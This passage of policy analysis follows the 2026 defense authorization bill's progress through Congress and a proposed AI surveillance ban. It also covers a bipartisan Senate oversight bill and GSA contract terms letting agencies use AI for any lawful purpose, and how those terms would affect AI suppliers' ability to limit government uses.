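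The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill, *S. 4784* (2026), reached the full Senate on 15 June. Democrats blocked it on 14 July for reasons unrelated to AI. They objected to the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). By 15 October the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, as Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

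A week later, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include strong rules on AI in the defense bill. The bill's contents remained in dispute on 12 November, when Democrats were trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026). The two chambers normally negotiate a compromise and vote on it in December or January, and they could drop the surveillance ban in those negotiations.

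Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported on 8 October that a smaller bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Voluntary guidance would not stop one supplier from undercutting another, but regular reports could supply some of the missing evidence about safeguards and the Pentagon's use of commercial AI.

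### Terms that would make every supplier give in

A rule that applies to every supplier can also remove limits. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for agencies across the government, proposed terms that would let agencies use AI systems for any lawful purpose. Hegseth's order had already imposed a similar clause on the Pentagon's suppliers, and the GSA's terms would do the same for suppliers to civilian agencies.

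The terms would end competition over limits by giving every supplier the same choice between accepting the clause and losing the work. That could help companies that wanted to refuse, because a buyer that has to offer everyone the same terms would find it harder to split them. Refusing would also become much more expensive, because a company that lost only its Pentagon contracts in 2026 could lose its civilian ones as well. One willing competitor would still be enough to replace it.

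The surveillance ban and the GSA's clause could both take effect, because a contract for any lawful purpose would not permit a use that a statute forbids. Suppliers would then have little say in how the government used their systems, and people's protection would depend on how well Congress wrote the ban.
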